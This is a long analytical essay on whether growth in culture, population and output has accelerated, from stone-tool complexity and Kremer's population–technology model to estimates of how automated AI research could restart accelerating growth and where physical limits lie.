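### When ideas feed on ideas

The numbers of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries have at times grown exponentially. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) used mathematical models and found that copying alone cannot produce such growth, and that existing culture also has to make people more creative.

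Suppose a town's musicians write 10 new songs a year and forget 1 percent of the songs they know. Their repertoire levels off at 1,000 songs, where the losses equal the gains. If each existing song also inspires 0.03 new ones a year, the repertoire never levels off. In the long run it grows by 2 percent a year and doubles every 35 years. In symbols,

dX/dt = c + (b − λ)·X

where X is the number of songs, c is the number written from scratch each year, b is the number that each existing song inspires and λ is the share forgotten. If b is larger than λ, growth is eventually exponential.

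Combining ideas could have a stronger effect. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If a fixed share of all pairs led to something useful every year, growth would be roughly hyperbolic. *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2020) models people combining existing items into new ones while some items disappear. The number of items stays fairly flat for a long time and then rises sharply. Live Science's *'Sim' Culture* describes another model, in which bursts of new tools occur because some inventions depend on others. So a sudden rise in the archaeological record doesn't necessarily mean that brains or the climate had just changed.

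But people have to test the combinations. A workshop that can test 50 pairs a year gains little when the number of untested pairs rises from thousands to millions. The pace of invention then depends on how many people are searching and how well they choose what to test.

Counts of scientific output have grown fast, but at a mostly steady rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) cites figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. The number of journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, and about every 15 years after that, so the growth rate rose around 1750 and then stayed constant. Price also found that the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. He expected the growth of science to level off eventually.

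### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools provide the longest record of human technique. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured how complicated the tools were to make by breaking each method into steps, such as preparing the edge of a stone before striking it. Their data, described in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, cover 100 archaeological sites and 33 possible steps.

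As a baseline for how complicated a tool can get without cumulative culture, the researchers used tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, and experiments in which beginners chipped stones or flakes came off at random. The table gives the number of steps in each period, from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

| Period | Steps to make a tool | Compared with tools that need no cumulative culture |
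|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | Within the same range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Overlapping, or slightly higher |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Often far higher |

Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. If the longest method in each period appeared by the end of that period, the highest number of steps rose from 6 to 7 over 1.2 million years, then from 7 to 18 in at most 600,000 years, so its doubling time fell from about 5.4 million years to 440,000 or less. This is acceleration in the strict sense, but data from three periods can show only one change in the growth rate.

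The date is uncertain. In *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) compared nearly 1,200 collections of tools and concluded that human ancestors relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. Paige also found the best support for faster accumulation within the last million years, but warned that dating errors and the larger number of recent sites could affect this result. Archaeologists who sample more sites are more likely to find an unusually complicated tool, even if toolmaking has not changed.

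That problem does not explain why the minimum rose from 1 step to 4 and then 5, because a larger sample should include simpler methods as well as more complicated ones. By McShea's test, a rising minimum suggests that something was pushing toolmaking toward greater complexity, unless archaeologists have been less likely to record simple methods from recent periods.

Other measures also show a rise. *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior* compares the actions of modern people reproducing Oldowan tools, from about 2.5 million years ago, and Acheulean tools, from about 500,000 years ago. Both kinds took the same basic actions, but the Acheulean sequences were more complex. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts the levels of nested goals in toolmaking, and finds four for Oldowan flakes and six for late Acheulean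 ones. Neither comparison can show whether the rise accelerated, because each has only two points.

Archaeologists also disagree about when toolmakers began to depend on copying. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that individuals could have reinvented the earliest techniques themselves, prompted at most by other people's tools. That fits a late start for cumulative culture. Stone tools may also be a poor guide to technology as a whole, since wood, fibre and hide mostly rot. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, no existing dataset properly tests whether technology in general has become more complex.

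### Complexity in whole societies

The Seshat databank holds historical and archaeological information about societies from the last 10,000 years. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues analysed 414 of these societies from 30 regions, using 51 variables that included population, levels of government, writing and money. Societies that scored high on one characteristic usually scored high on the others, so a single scale captured about three-quarters of the variation.

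That result makes it reasonable to treat social complexity as one quantity, which biologists cannot do for the complexity of organisms. But it does not show how fast societies moved up the scale, or that they moved smoothly. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, grouped 271 societies in an improved version of the data and found two clearly separate types, which contained five smaller clusters. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* found that societies first grew in size, then improved their record-keeping and economic systems, and then grew larger still. A society that outgrew its methods of handling information apparently had to improve them before it could grow much further.

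These studies do not independently confirm one another. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* reviews eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which use Seshat and so share its gaps and coding decisions.

*Rise of the war machines* used Seshat to investigate what made military technology advance before the Industrial Revolution. World population, connections between regions, and earlier advances such as ironworking and horse riding were all strong predictors. The size and government of individual states mattered little. This suggests that inventions depended on how many people could contribute to a shared stock of ideas, not on how complex any one society had become.

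### Losing what earlier generations knew

Culture can also become simpler, and the best-known case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much smaller range of tools than people on the mainland. Excavations show that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped doing both.

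In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that Tasmania had too few people to maintain its skills. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the best toolmaker. Most people do worse, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the next generation's model. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β·(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people, α is the typical loss in copying and β measures how much people's results vary. In a large group, someone is likely to surpass the old master. If α is nine times β, a group of about 4,600 can just maintain the skill and a smaller one slowly loses it. If α is ten times β, the group needs about 12,400 people.

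Critics reply that Tasmanians may have given up fishing because hunting paid better, and that the tools hunter-gatherers use depend heavily on their environment. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* finds that population size matters much less in models of this kind when complexity is defined by how strongly the parts of a technique depend on one another. The evidence cannot yet show which definition is right. Tasmania is therefore a weak test of why people lose techniques, although it is a good example of the loss itself.

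### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, which they estimated as roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The formula gives 6.7 billion for 2000, not far above the actual 6.1 billion or so. For 2020 it gives 26 billion, but the actual population was under 8 billion.

Von Foerster and colleagues had a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. If two separate populations each grow by 1 percent a year, their total also grows by 1 percent, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. But people compete with each other for food, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up.

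The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model of the whole loop. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the output of a world with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·p^α

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and α is below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/p = A·p^(α−1), which falls as population grows.

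Kremer then assumes, following the economist Thomas Malthus, that when income is above some subsistence level ȳ, population grows until income falls back to it. That gives A = ȳ·p^(1−α), so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, population grows three times as fast.

Finally, suppose each person has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs no more to make when more people use it, so the growth rate of technology is g·p, where g is the average person's contribution. Putting the two parts together gives

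growth rate of population = g·p / (1 − α)

If the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. This means φ is 2 in the general growth equation, so growth is hyperbolic. The derivation does not use any law of complexity.

Kremer's formula predicts that the growth rate divided by the population stays constant. The table tests this against his own figures. Each growth rate is the average from that date to the next one in the full list.

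| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 15,400 | 1.1% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | 2,100 | 6.7% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 500 | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 1,240 | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 370 | 0.7% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 | 0.6% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 155 | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 | 0.5% |
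| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 | 0.4% |

The prediction holds fairly well from 1000 to 1960, although the full list includes centuries without growth, such as those of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. It fits the data poorly before 1000. The last column varies by a factor of 20, and the doubling time more than doubled between 1000 BC and AD 1. The doubling times still show a large overall acceleration.

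Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Those that started with more people went on to have faster growth in technology and population. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on fitting one curve to one history. But the comparison covers only a few regions, and the more populous ones also had more land and a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate.

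Henrich's model implies a much weaker effect of population than Kremer's, in which ten times as many people improve technology ten times as fast. In Henrich's model, each tenfold increase in population adds the same fixed amount to the improvement in skill per generation. A larger population speeds up improvement in both models, but population size alone would not make growth hyperbolic unless its effect were much closer to the one in Kremer's model.

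### A smooth curve or separate jumps

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth was exponential for long periods and sped up only when a new way of living took over. His paper on growth modes describes world economic output since 2 million BC as three such periods. In his formula, each period can replace the last suddenly or gradually.

| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
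| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's curve has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. Its weakest part is the industrial mode, which has a doubling time of 6.3 years. World output never doubled that fast. It was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and Hanson expected this time to shorten during a slow transition, but the doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19 years.

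Hanson estimates that output would double about every two weeks after another jump in the growth rate, if that jump were about as large as the last two or three. Two or three jumps are a very small sample for predicting an economy that nobody has seen.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to the smooth curve with better statistics. Earlier researchers mostly drew a curve through the data and treated the misses as separate errors. But a plague or a good century affects everything that follows, because it changes how many people are available to invent things. Roodman's equation is, in simplified form,

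growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

where y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Without δ and the shocks, this would be the general growth equation with a φ of 1 + B, so a B above 0 means acceleration in the strict sense. From data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

With that value, and ignoring the shocks, each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. After a doubling of 19 years, the next would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and infinitely many would occur before about 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, partly because its predicted growth rate for an economy of today's size is higher than the actual rate. The same model fitted to population alone gives 2175.

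Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the human economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could accelerate or collapse. In one version of the model, where production uses up natural resources, output rises sharply and then falls to zero.

The model also underpredicts output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 growth has fallen steadily further below its predictions. Random shocks to a smooth process should not produce such a consistent pattern of errors. The pattern looks more like an industrial jump followed by a slowdown.

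### How little the early data can show

AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that growth followed a long-running hyperbola. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he argues that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single jump explains this at least as well as a hyperbola does. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

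Other datasets do little to fill the gap, because their compilers borrowed from one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose figures many economists use, relied heavily on the same 1978 population atlas as Kremer for dates before 1500. Estimates of output are even less reliable. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year for everyone before 10,000 BC, and fills gaps between later dates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows average income falling after the Black Death, when historians think income in Europe rose.

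A modest error in one population estimate can turn the apparent acceleration in growth into a slowdown. In Kremer's figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and about every 1,130 years from AD 1 to 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 50 percent higher, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years. An error of that size is quite possible, since one estimate that Roodman uses puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at 75 percent either way.

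The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that throwing out these figures removes one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration but does not favour jumps. He argued that growth kept speeding up within the better-documented centuries after 1500, a pattern that three pure exponentials fit badly. He added that a model with several jumps needs more numbers to describe it, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that growth before industrialisation may have been too irregular for either curve to fit and may have had a rough upper limit on its speed.

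In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output (a B of 1), although any B above 0 would lead to a singularity if it continued. He accepted that the accelerations may have come in episodes, possibly all of them in the past, but pointed out that such jumps do not rule out a singularity, because a series of ever faster growth modes like Hanson's would also reach one.

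Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to acceleration. That is fair for the whole 12,000 years, but the evidence for acceleration is much stronger after 1500. In Kremer's table, the population's doubling time falls from 280 years to 155, 83 and 34, a change far too large for data errors to explain. The figures before 1500 can show that farmers multiplied faster than hunters had, but not whether growth among farmers was speeding up.

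### Fewer births after the 1960s

World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and had halved by 2020. The average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Even in the high version of the United Nations forecast that Roodman cites, population growth slows to 0.7 percent by 2100.

Kremer's simple model cannot explain this, because in it any extra income immediately leads to population growth. In his extended model, population takes time to grow, so when technology improves fast enough, income rises above subsistence and stays there. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children as their income rises. Economists usually add that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

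This broke the feedback loop between output and population. New ideas still raised output, but the gains went into higher incomes instead of more inventors. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the fall in births, together with economic theory, explains how income per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years even though world output accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. In the United States, income per person has grown exponentially since 1820, at an average of 1.7 percent a year, doubling about every 41 years.

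### More researchers for each improvement

Even steady growth has needed rapidly increasing research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided the growth of American productivity by the number of researchers, adjusted for what skilled workers earn. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had slowed, so the growth produced by each unit of research had fallen to about a fortieth of its earlier level. They found similar declines for crops, medicines and computer chips.

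The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had earlier proposed an equation that describes this:

dA/dt = g·R·A^φ

where A is technology and R is the amount of research. According to Roodman, the American figures imply a φ of about −2.1. Each doubling of technology then takes about 8.6 times as much research as the one before. In the long run, technology grows at the growth rate of research divided by 1 − φ. Research effort that rises by 3.7 percent a year therefore sustains productivity growth of only about 1.2 percent. If the number of researchers stopped rising, that growth would gradually fall towards zero.

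Later studies disagree about the cause. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020) found falling research productivity in Germany and China too. But Teresa Fort and colleagues argued in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025) that American researchers now produce more patents each, and that the link between patents and company growth has been fairly stable. In their data, the slowdown comes from a fall in growth unrelated to patents. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since companies can file more without inventing more. Their result casts doubt on the explanation that good ideas are running out, but not on the finding that economies now get less growth from each researcher.

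Harder research does not necessarily prevent acceleration. Putting Jones's equation into Kremer's model makes the growth rate of population proportional to

p^(1 − (1−α)(1−φ))

where 1 − α is the share of output that depends on land. If the exponent is above 0, growth accelerates in the strict sense. With a land share of one-third and a φ of 0, the exponent is about 0.67. With the same land share and the American value of −2.1, it is almost exactly 0, so growth is merely exponential. If the land share is one-tenth, which Kremer considers possible when the model includes machines and buildings, the exponent is about 0.7 even with the American value.

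This may be why Garfinkel found that Kremer's model might no longer predict hyperbolic growth when he used recent data to estimate one of its main parameters. Roodman's estimate over 12,000 years implies roughly constant returns to investment in technology, but it comes from fitting data on output, not from measuring research. Modern research data are better but cover less than a century, and applying them to early farmers requires the large assumption that invention was equally difficult then.

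### Whether population is enough

Kremer's loop and a general law of accelerating complexity both predict accelerating growth, so the acceleration from 1500 to the 1960s is not evidence for one over the other. The years since then are a better test. Population growth has slowed and output has stopped accelerating, as the loop predicts once higher output no longer leads to more births. A general law gives no obvious reason for the acceleration to stop when people have fewer children.

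The simplest version of the loop fails this test too. World population has more than doubled since 1960, so Kremer's first equation predicts that technology should now improve more than twice as fast, but productivity figures show no comparable increase. The model must also include diminishing returns to research. The number of people looking for ideas can then explain both the acceleration and its end, without assuming that complexity tends to increase by itself.

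This explanation does not account for why industry took off in the eighteenth century rather than earlier or later, and Garfinkel thinks it overstates how much invention contributed to growth before then. It also does not cover the stone tools, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of several, how many toolmakers were alive 600,000 years ago.

Kurzweil's third premise, that each stage's products speed the next, nevertheless has better support here than anywhere in biology. Better farming fed more inventors, which probably helped growth accelerate in the strict sense for at least four and a half centuries. But this feedback depended on extra food leading to more people, and it weakened within a few decades when families chose to have fewer children. It could restart only if higher output added researchers in some other way.

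## Which limits a non-biological intelligence would remove

The loop between output and population weakened when richer families had fewer children. Software that can do research could restart it, because its owners can spend extra output on computers and run more copies. Copying is one of several advantages that Kurzweil claims for machines in his fifth premise. A few of them remove a biological limit, but most loosen one or replace it with an engineering limit.

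### Brains and machines compared

| Limit | In biology or culture | In engineered systems | What engineering does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | 25–30 years in humans, 20 minutes at best in *E. coli* | Seconds to decades, depending on the part | Loosens it |
| Blind variation | Mutations arise whether or not they would help | Designers choose changes but must still test them | Loosens it |
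| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second | About 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre | Loosens it |
| Skull size | About 1.4 litres of brain | A building or more | Replaces it with signal delay and cooling |
| Energy supply | 20 watts | Many megawatts | Replaces it with the supply and price of electricity |
| Learning that dies with the learner | About 20 years to educate each researcher | Minutes to copy a trained system | Removes it |
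| Slow speech | About 40 bits per second | Billions of bits per second | Loosens it |
| Slow population growth | 2 percent a year at its peak | As fast as owners can add chips or improve software | Replaces it with the supply of chips and power |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the range of generation times. An AI system can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds. A better training method takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

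Faster signals would allow an engineered mind to be larger than a brain or to think faster, but size and thinking speed trade off against each other. A signal at 120 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in a little over a thousandth of a second. Light in a fibre travels 250 kilometres in that time, so an engineered mind could be that wide with no more delay than a brain. To think a thousand times faster with the same relative delay, it would have to fit within 250 metres, and to think a million times faster, within 25 centimetres.

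Brains are still energy-efficient compared with AI chips. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs slightly more in ordinary use, but draws roughly 35 times as much power. Engineers can supply that extra power, which evolution could not do for an animal that has to find its own food.

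Copying is the clearest gain. A fast network link, at 100 billion bits per second, could transfer a trained system of, for example, a trillion one-byte numbers in 80 seconds, while speaking the same amount of information would take more than 6,000 years. Erdil and Besiroglu add that developers can spread the cost of training over every copy, and can copy only the best system they have. Each copy also inherits any faults in that system.

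The number of copies still has a limit. In Hanson's economic models, which Sandberg reviews, human-level software multiplies until resources run short, and consumption per mind tends to fall. Food supply similarly limited farming populations, but they took decades to reach that limit.

### A thousand fast scientists

Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. For them, one year would be like a millennium. They would improve their own minds, and once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

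The argument needs four premises:

1. Machines can do all the intellectual work of a scientist.
2. They can do it a thousand times faster than people.
3. Research advances in proportion to the time spent thinking.
4. Each round of improvement makes the next round at least as productive.

If we grant the first premise, physics does not rule out the second, given how slow nerve signals are. A million hours is 114 years, so Kurzweil gets his century from speed alone, without counting the number of scientists or their greater intelligence.

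The third premise fails wherever research has to wait for something. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for cells to grow or a prototype to wear out. Scientists who think a thousand times faster finish the thinking in about three days, so the project takes about a year, a tenth of the original time. If they think a million times faster, they finish the thinking in about five minutes, which saves only another three days.

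Kurzweil can reply that better scientists would need fewer experiments, run more at once and replace some with simulations. That is plausible, but it depends on the scientists being more intelligent as well as faster.

### Whether faster thought is greater intelligence

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing power grows very rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become far more intelligent than people. Suppose a computer simulates a city and its inhabitants, and then becomes a thousand times faster. The inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world seems to slow down. They make the same discoveries and the same mistakes, but sooner by our clocks. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants instead, the city may produce more inventions per year, but no individual becomes more intelligent.

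If only the thinkers speed up, and not their surroundings, they have longer to consider each observation, which should improve their decisions, although they receive fewer new facts per hour of thought. How much they gain depends on the problem. Extra time doesn't help in tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to learn, but in chess a longer search finds better moves. Hutter adds that many learning algorithms stop improving before they reach the best answer, however much computing power they have, and that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

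Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, faster thought counts as greater intelligence when there is a deadline or when more calculation gives a better answer, but not when the thinker lacks information or uses a method that more time cannot improve. Kurzweil's scientists would face both kinds of problem.

It is also unclear what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Hutter's formal measure runs from 0 to 1, and no real computer could match the perfect agent at the top. Successive programs scoring 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 seem to be levelling off. If we convert each score I to 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, which looks like an explosion. Hutter doubts that people are already near the top of the scale but cannot rule it out.

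Growth models mostly avoid this difficulty by counting how much research AI systems do, which makes them models of what Ord calls a "labour explosion". He points out that these models may understate what could happen, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Copies that restore the feedback loop

Erdil and Besiroglu describe an economy that produces

Y = A·K^β

where Y and A are output and technology, as in Kremer's model, and K is everything that output can buy more of. With human workers, K includes only machines and buildings. If AI systems and robots can do all the work, K includes the workers too. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K while technology stays the same.

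To allow for ideas getting harder to find, we need a second number, r, which is how many times technology doubles when research effort doubles. Bloom's data on American productivity give an r of about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only 25 percent. This r is equivalent to a φ of −2.1 in Jones's equation, since r = 1/(1 − φ).

If research effort grows along with K, doubling K multiplies output by 2^(β + r). Growth accelerates in the strict sense when output more than doubles, which requires β + r > 1. The table uses r = 0.32 throughout.

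| Who does the work | β | β + r | Output when K doubles | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.5 times | No |
| AI, with no fixed inputs | 1.0 | 1.32 | 2.5 times | Yes |
| AI, with 20 percent fixed inputs | 0.8 | 1.12 | 2.2 times | Yes |
| AI, with 40 percent fixed inputs | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.9 times | No |

The assumption in the first row is generous, because research effort can double there even though the researchers are people. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas cancels the gain from copying when fixed inputs, such as land, which nobody can make more of, account for more than 32 percent of production. Kremer's model has the same threshold when Jones's equation is added. The 32 percent comes from past human research. If r fell to 0.1, fixed inputs of more than 10 percent would prevent acceleration.

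Cheap AI workers could bring fast growth even if technology did not improve. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing power equal to one brain costs about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, world output would grow by 30 percent a year if people invested a fifth of their income, a normal share for a rich country. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations as they assume, the cost is $150,000, and even investing all income would barely be enough. But hardware prices were halving about every 2.5 years, so a tenfold error would delay this growth by about eight years.

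The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. Giving every AI worker a $100,000 robot would raise the necessary investment from a fifth of income to more than four-fifths. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the estimate is much stronger for office work than for building and farming.

### More researchers on the same chips

A company can also get more AI researchers without buying chips. If better software halves the computing power each one needs, twice as many can run. But because the chips are a fixed input, r has to exceed 1 by itself, and the 0.32 for the American economy would be far too low.

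Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, collect estimates of r for several kinds of software. These range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems, with linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources) at 1.1 and image recognition at 1.4. For AI software after full automation, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

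The next table shows how much software doubling times vary across that range. If researchers do not duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The first doubling takes a year in every case.

| r | First four doubling times (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96, 272 | Growth soon slows to a crawl |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential growth |
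| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | Infinite after about 9 years |
| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4, 2.7 | Infinite after about 2.5 years |

Better data could narrow this range, but the existing data are poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r for image recognition, game-playing and language models, and get values both above and below 1. They warn that researchers have only very imperfect measures of the effort put into software and the resulting improvement.

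Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, assuming people don't choose to slow it down. The chance rises to about 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90 percent if AI and robots build them too. These broader feedback loops have higher returns, but each round takes longer because it requires building factories.

One of Davidson and Houlden's scenarios starts with 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people. Together the systems do 900,000 years of human research per year. Kurzweil's thousand scientists would do about the same, a million years, if we count only their speed. The scenario ends with 30 million systems that are more capable than any person and think 120 times as fast as people. That is 4,000 times as much research as at the start, or about twelve doublings.

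Davidson and Houlden think it about 60 percent likely that such a process would fit more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about 20 percent likely that it would fit in more than ten years. These probabilities are best read as informed opinion. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and a reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI laboratories.

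All these figures assume that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress before AI can do so. Greater efficiency means the same chips can do more research on tasks AI can already do, much like population growth among researchers. Greater capability means AI can do a larger share of the tasks. If people still have to do an essential task, adding a million more copies of the AI does little to speed up that task.

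Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. They calculate that this would happen if each extra point on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by about 15 percent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported working about four times as fast with AI after the index rose 16 points. That would be a gain of about 9 percent per point, a little over half of what is needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point has been increasing, so the average may understate the current gain.

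### Experiments, training and unfinished automation

Limited computing power for experiments can slow AI research, much as waiting for cells to grow slows biology. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run a thousandth as many experiments.

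In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that costly experiments and months of training are obstacles, but they find possible ways around both, such as making training faster. This would help for a while, but Ord expects training time to eventually reach a minimum.

A minimum time matters because the formulas that reach infinity assume improvements take effect continuously. In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems design faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take almost four years, and after that speed doubles once a month. Growth no longer accelerates, but speed still rises 4,096-fold every year.

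Ord proves a more general version of this result. If every round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so capability cannot become infinite by then. Growth can still accelerate if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord finds it plausible that the proportional gain would stay the same from round to round. Growth would then speed up during automation, continue exponentially at the new rate, and finally level off.

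Incomplete automation would also restrict growth. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which an AI system needs two processes whose computing requirements add together, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If both processes start out using the same amount of computing power, reducing the improvable one's use to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole system.

Erdil and Besiroglu apply similar reasoning to the economy. If AI does 90 percent of tasks almost for free, people can move to the remaining 10 percent. Output then rises about 100-fold if the automated tasks can partly substitute for the remaining ones, and 10-fold if they can't. If a quarter of tasks remain and are hard to substitute for, output rises about 8-fold. These are one-time gains, but an 8-fold gain over eight years would still mean growth of 30 percent a year.

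Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves proposed a limit on the research itself, the "complexity brake", in an article arguing that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises the idea: the more scientists understand about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Their article applies the same reasoning to AI research. AI Impacts objects that Allen offers no measurements of progress, so readers cannot tell whether the brake is strong enough to rule out a particular date.

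In the growth models, a complexity brake is a low r. An r of 0.32 already means that ideas get much harder to find. It prevents acceleration when the number of researchers is fixed, but not when copying makes β large enough. The objection would be stronger if r kept falling as a field advanced, which Davidson and colleagues expect to happen eventually in every field. The brake also applies less directly to AI than Allen supposed, because engineers have built systems that contribute to research without first understanding the brain in detail.

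### Physical ceilings

Some limits apply from the first day of full automation, including the number of chips, the power available to run them, and the time experiments take. Others would apply only after enormous growth. The table gives rough estimates of how far each quantity could grow before reaching its limit.

| Limit | Room for growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Habitable land to build on | 70-fold | 6 |
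| Sunlight reaching the Earth, compared with present energy use | 1,000-fold | 10 |
| Energy efficiency of chips that erase information | 60,000-fold | 16 |
| The Sun's total output, compared with present energy use | 10 trillion-fold | 43 |
| Information in a one-kilogram, one-metre object, compared with a one-terabyte AI system | 10³⁰-fold | 100 |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, with no gains in efficiency, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would run out of land after about 16 years and sunlight after about 26. They conclude that neither limit would prevent a period of very fast growth, and that widespread automation is about as likely as not to bring such growth this century.

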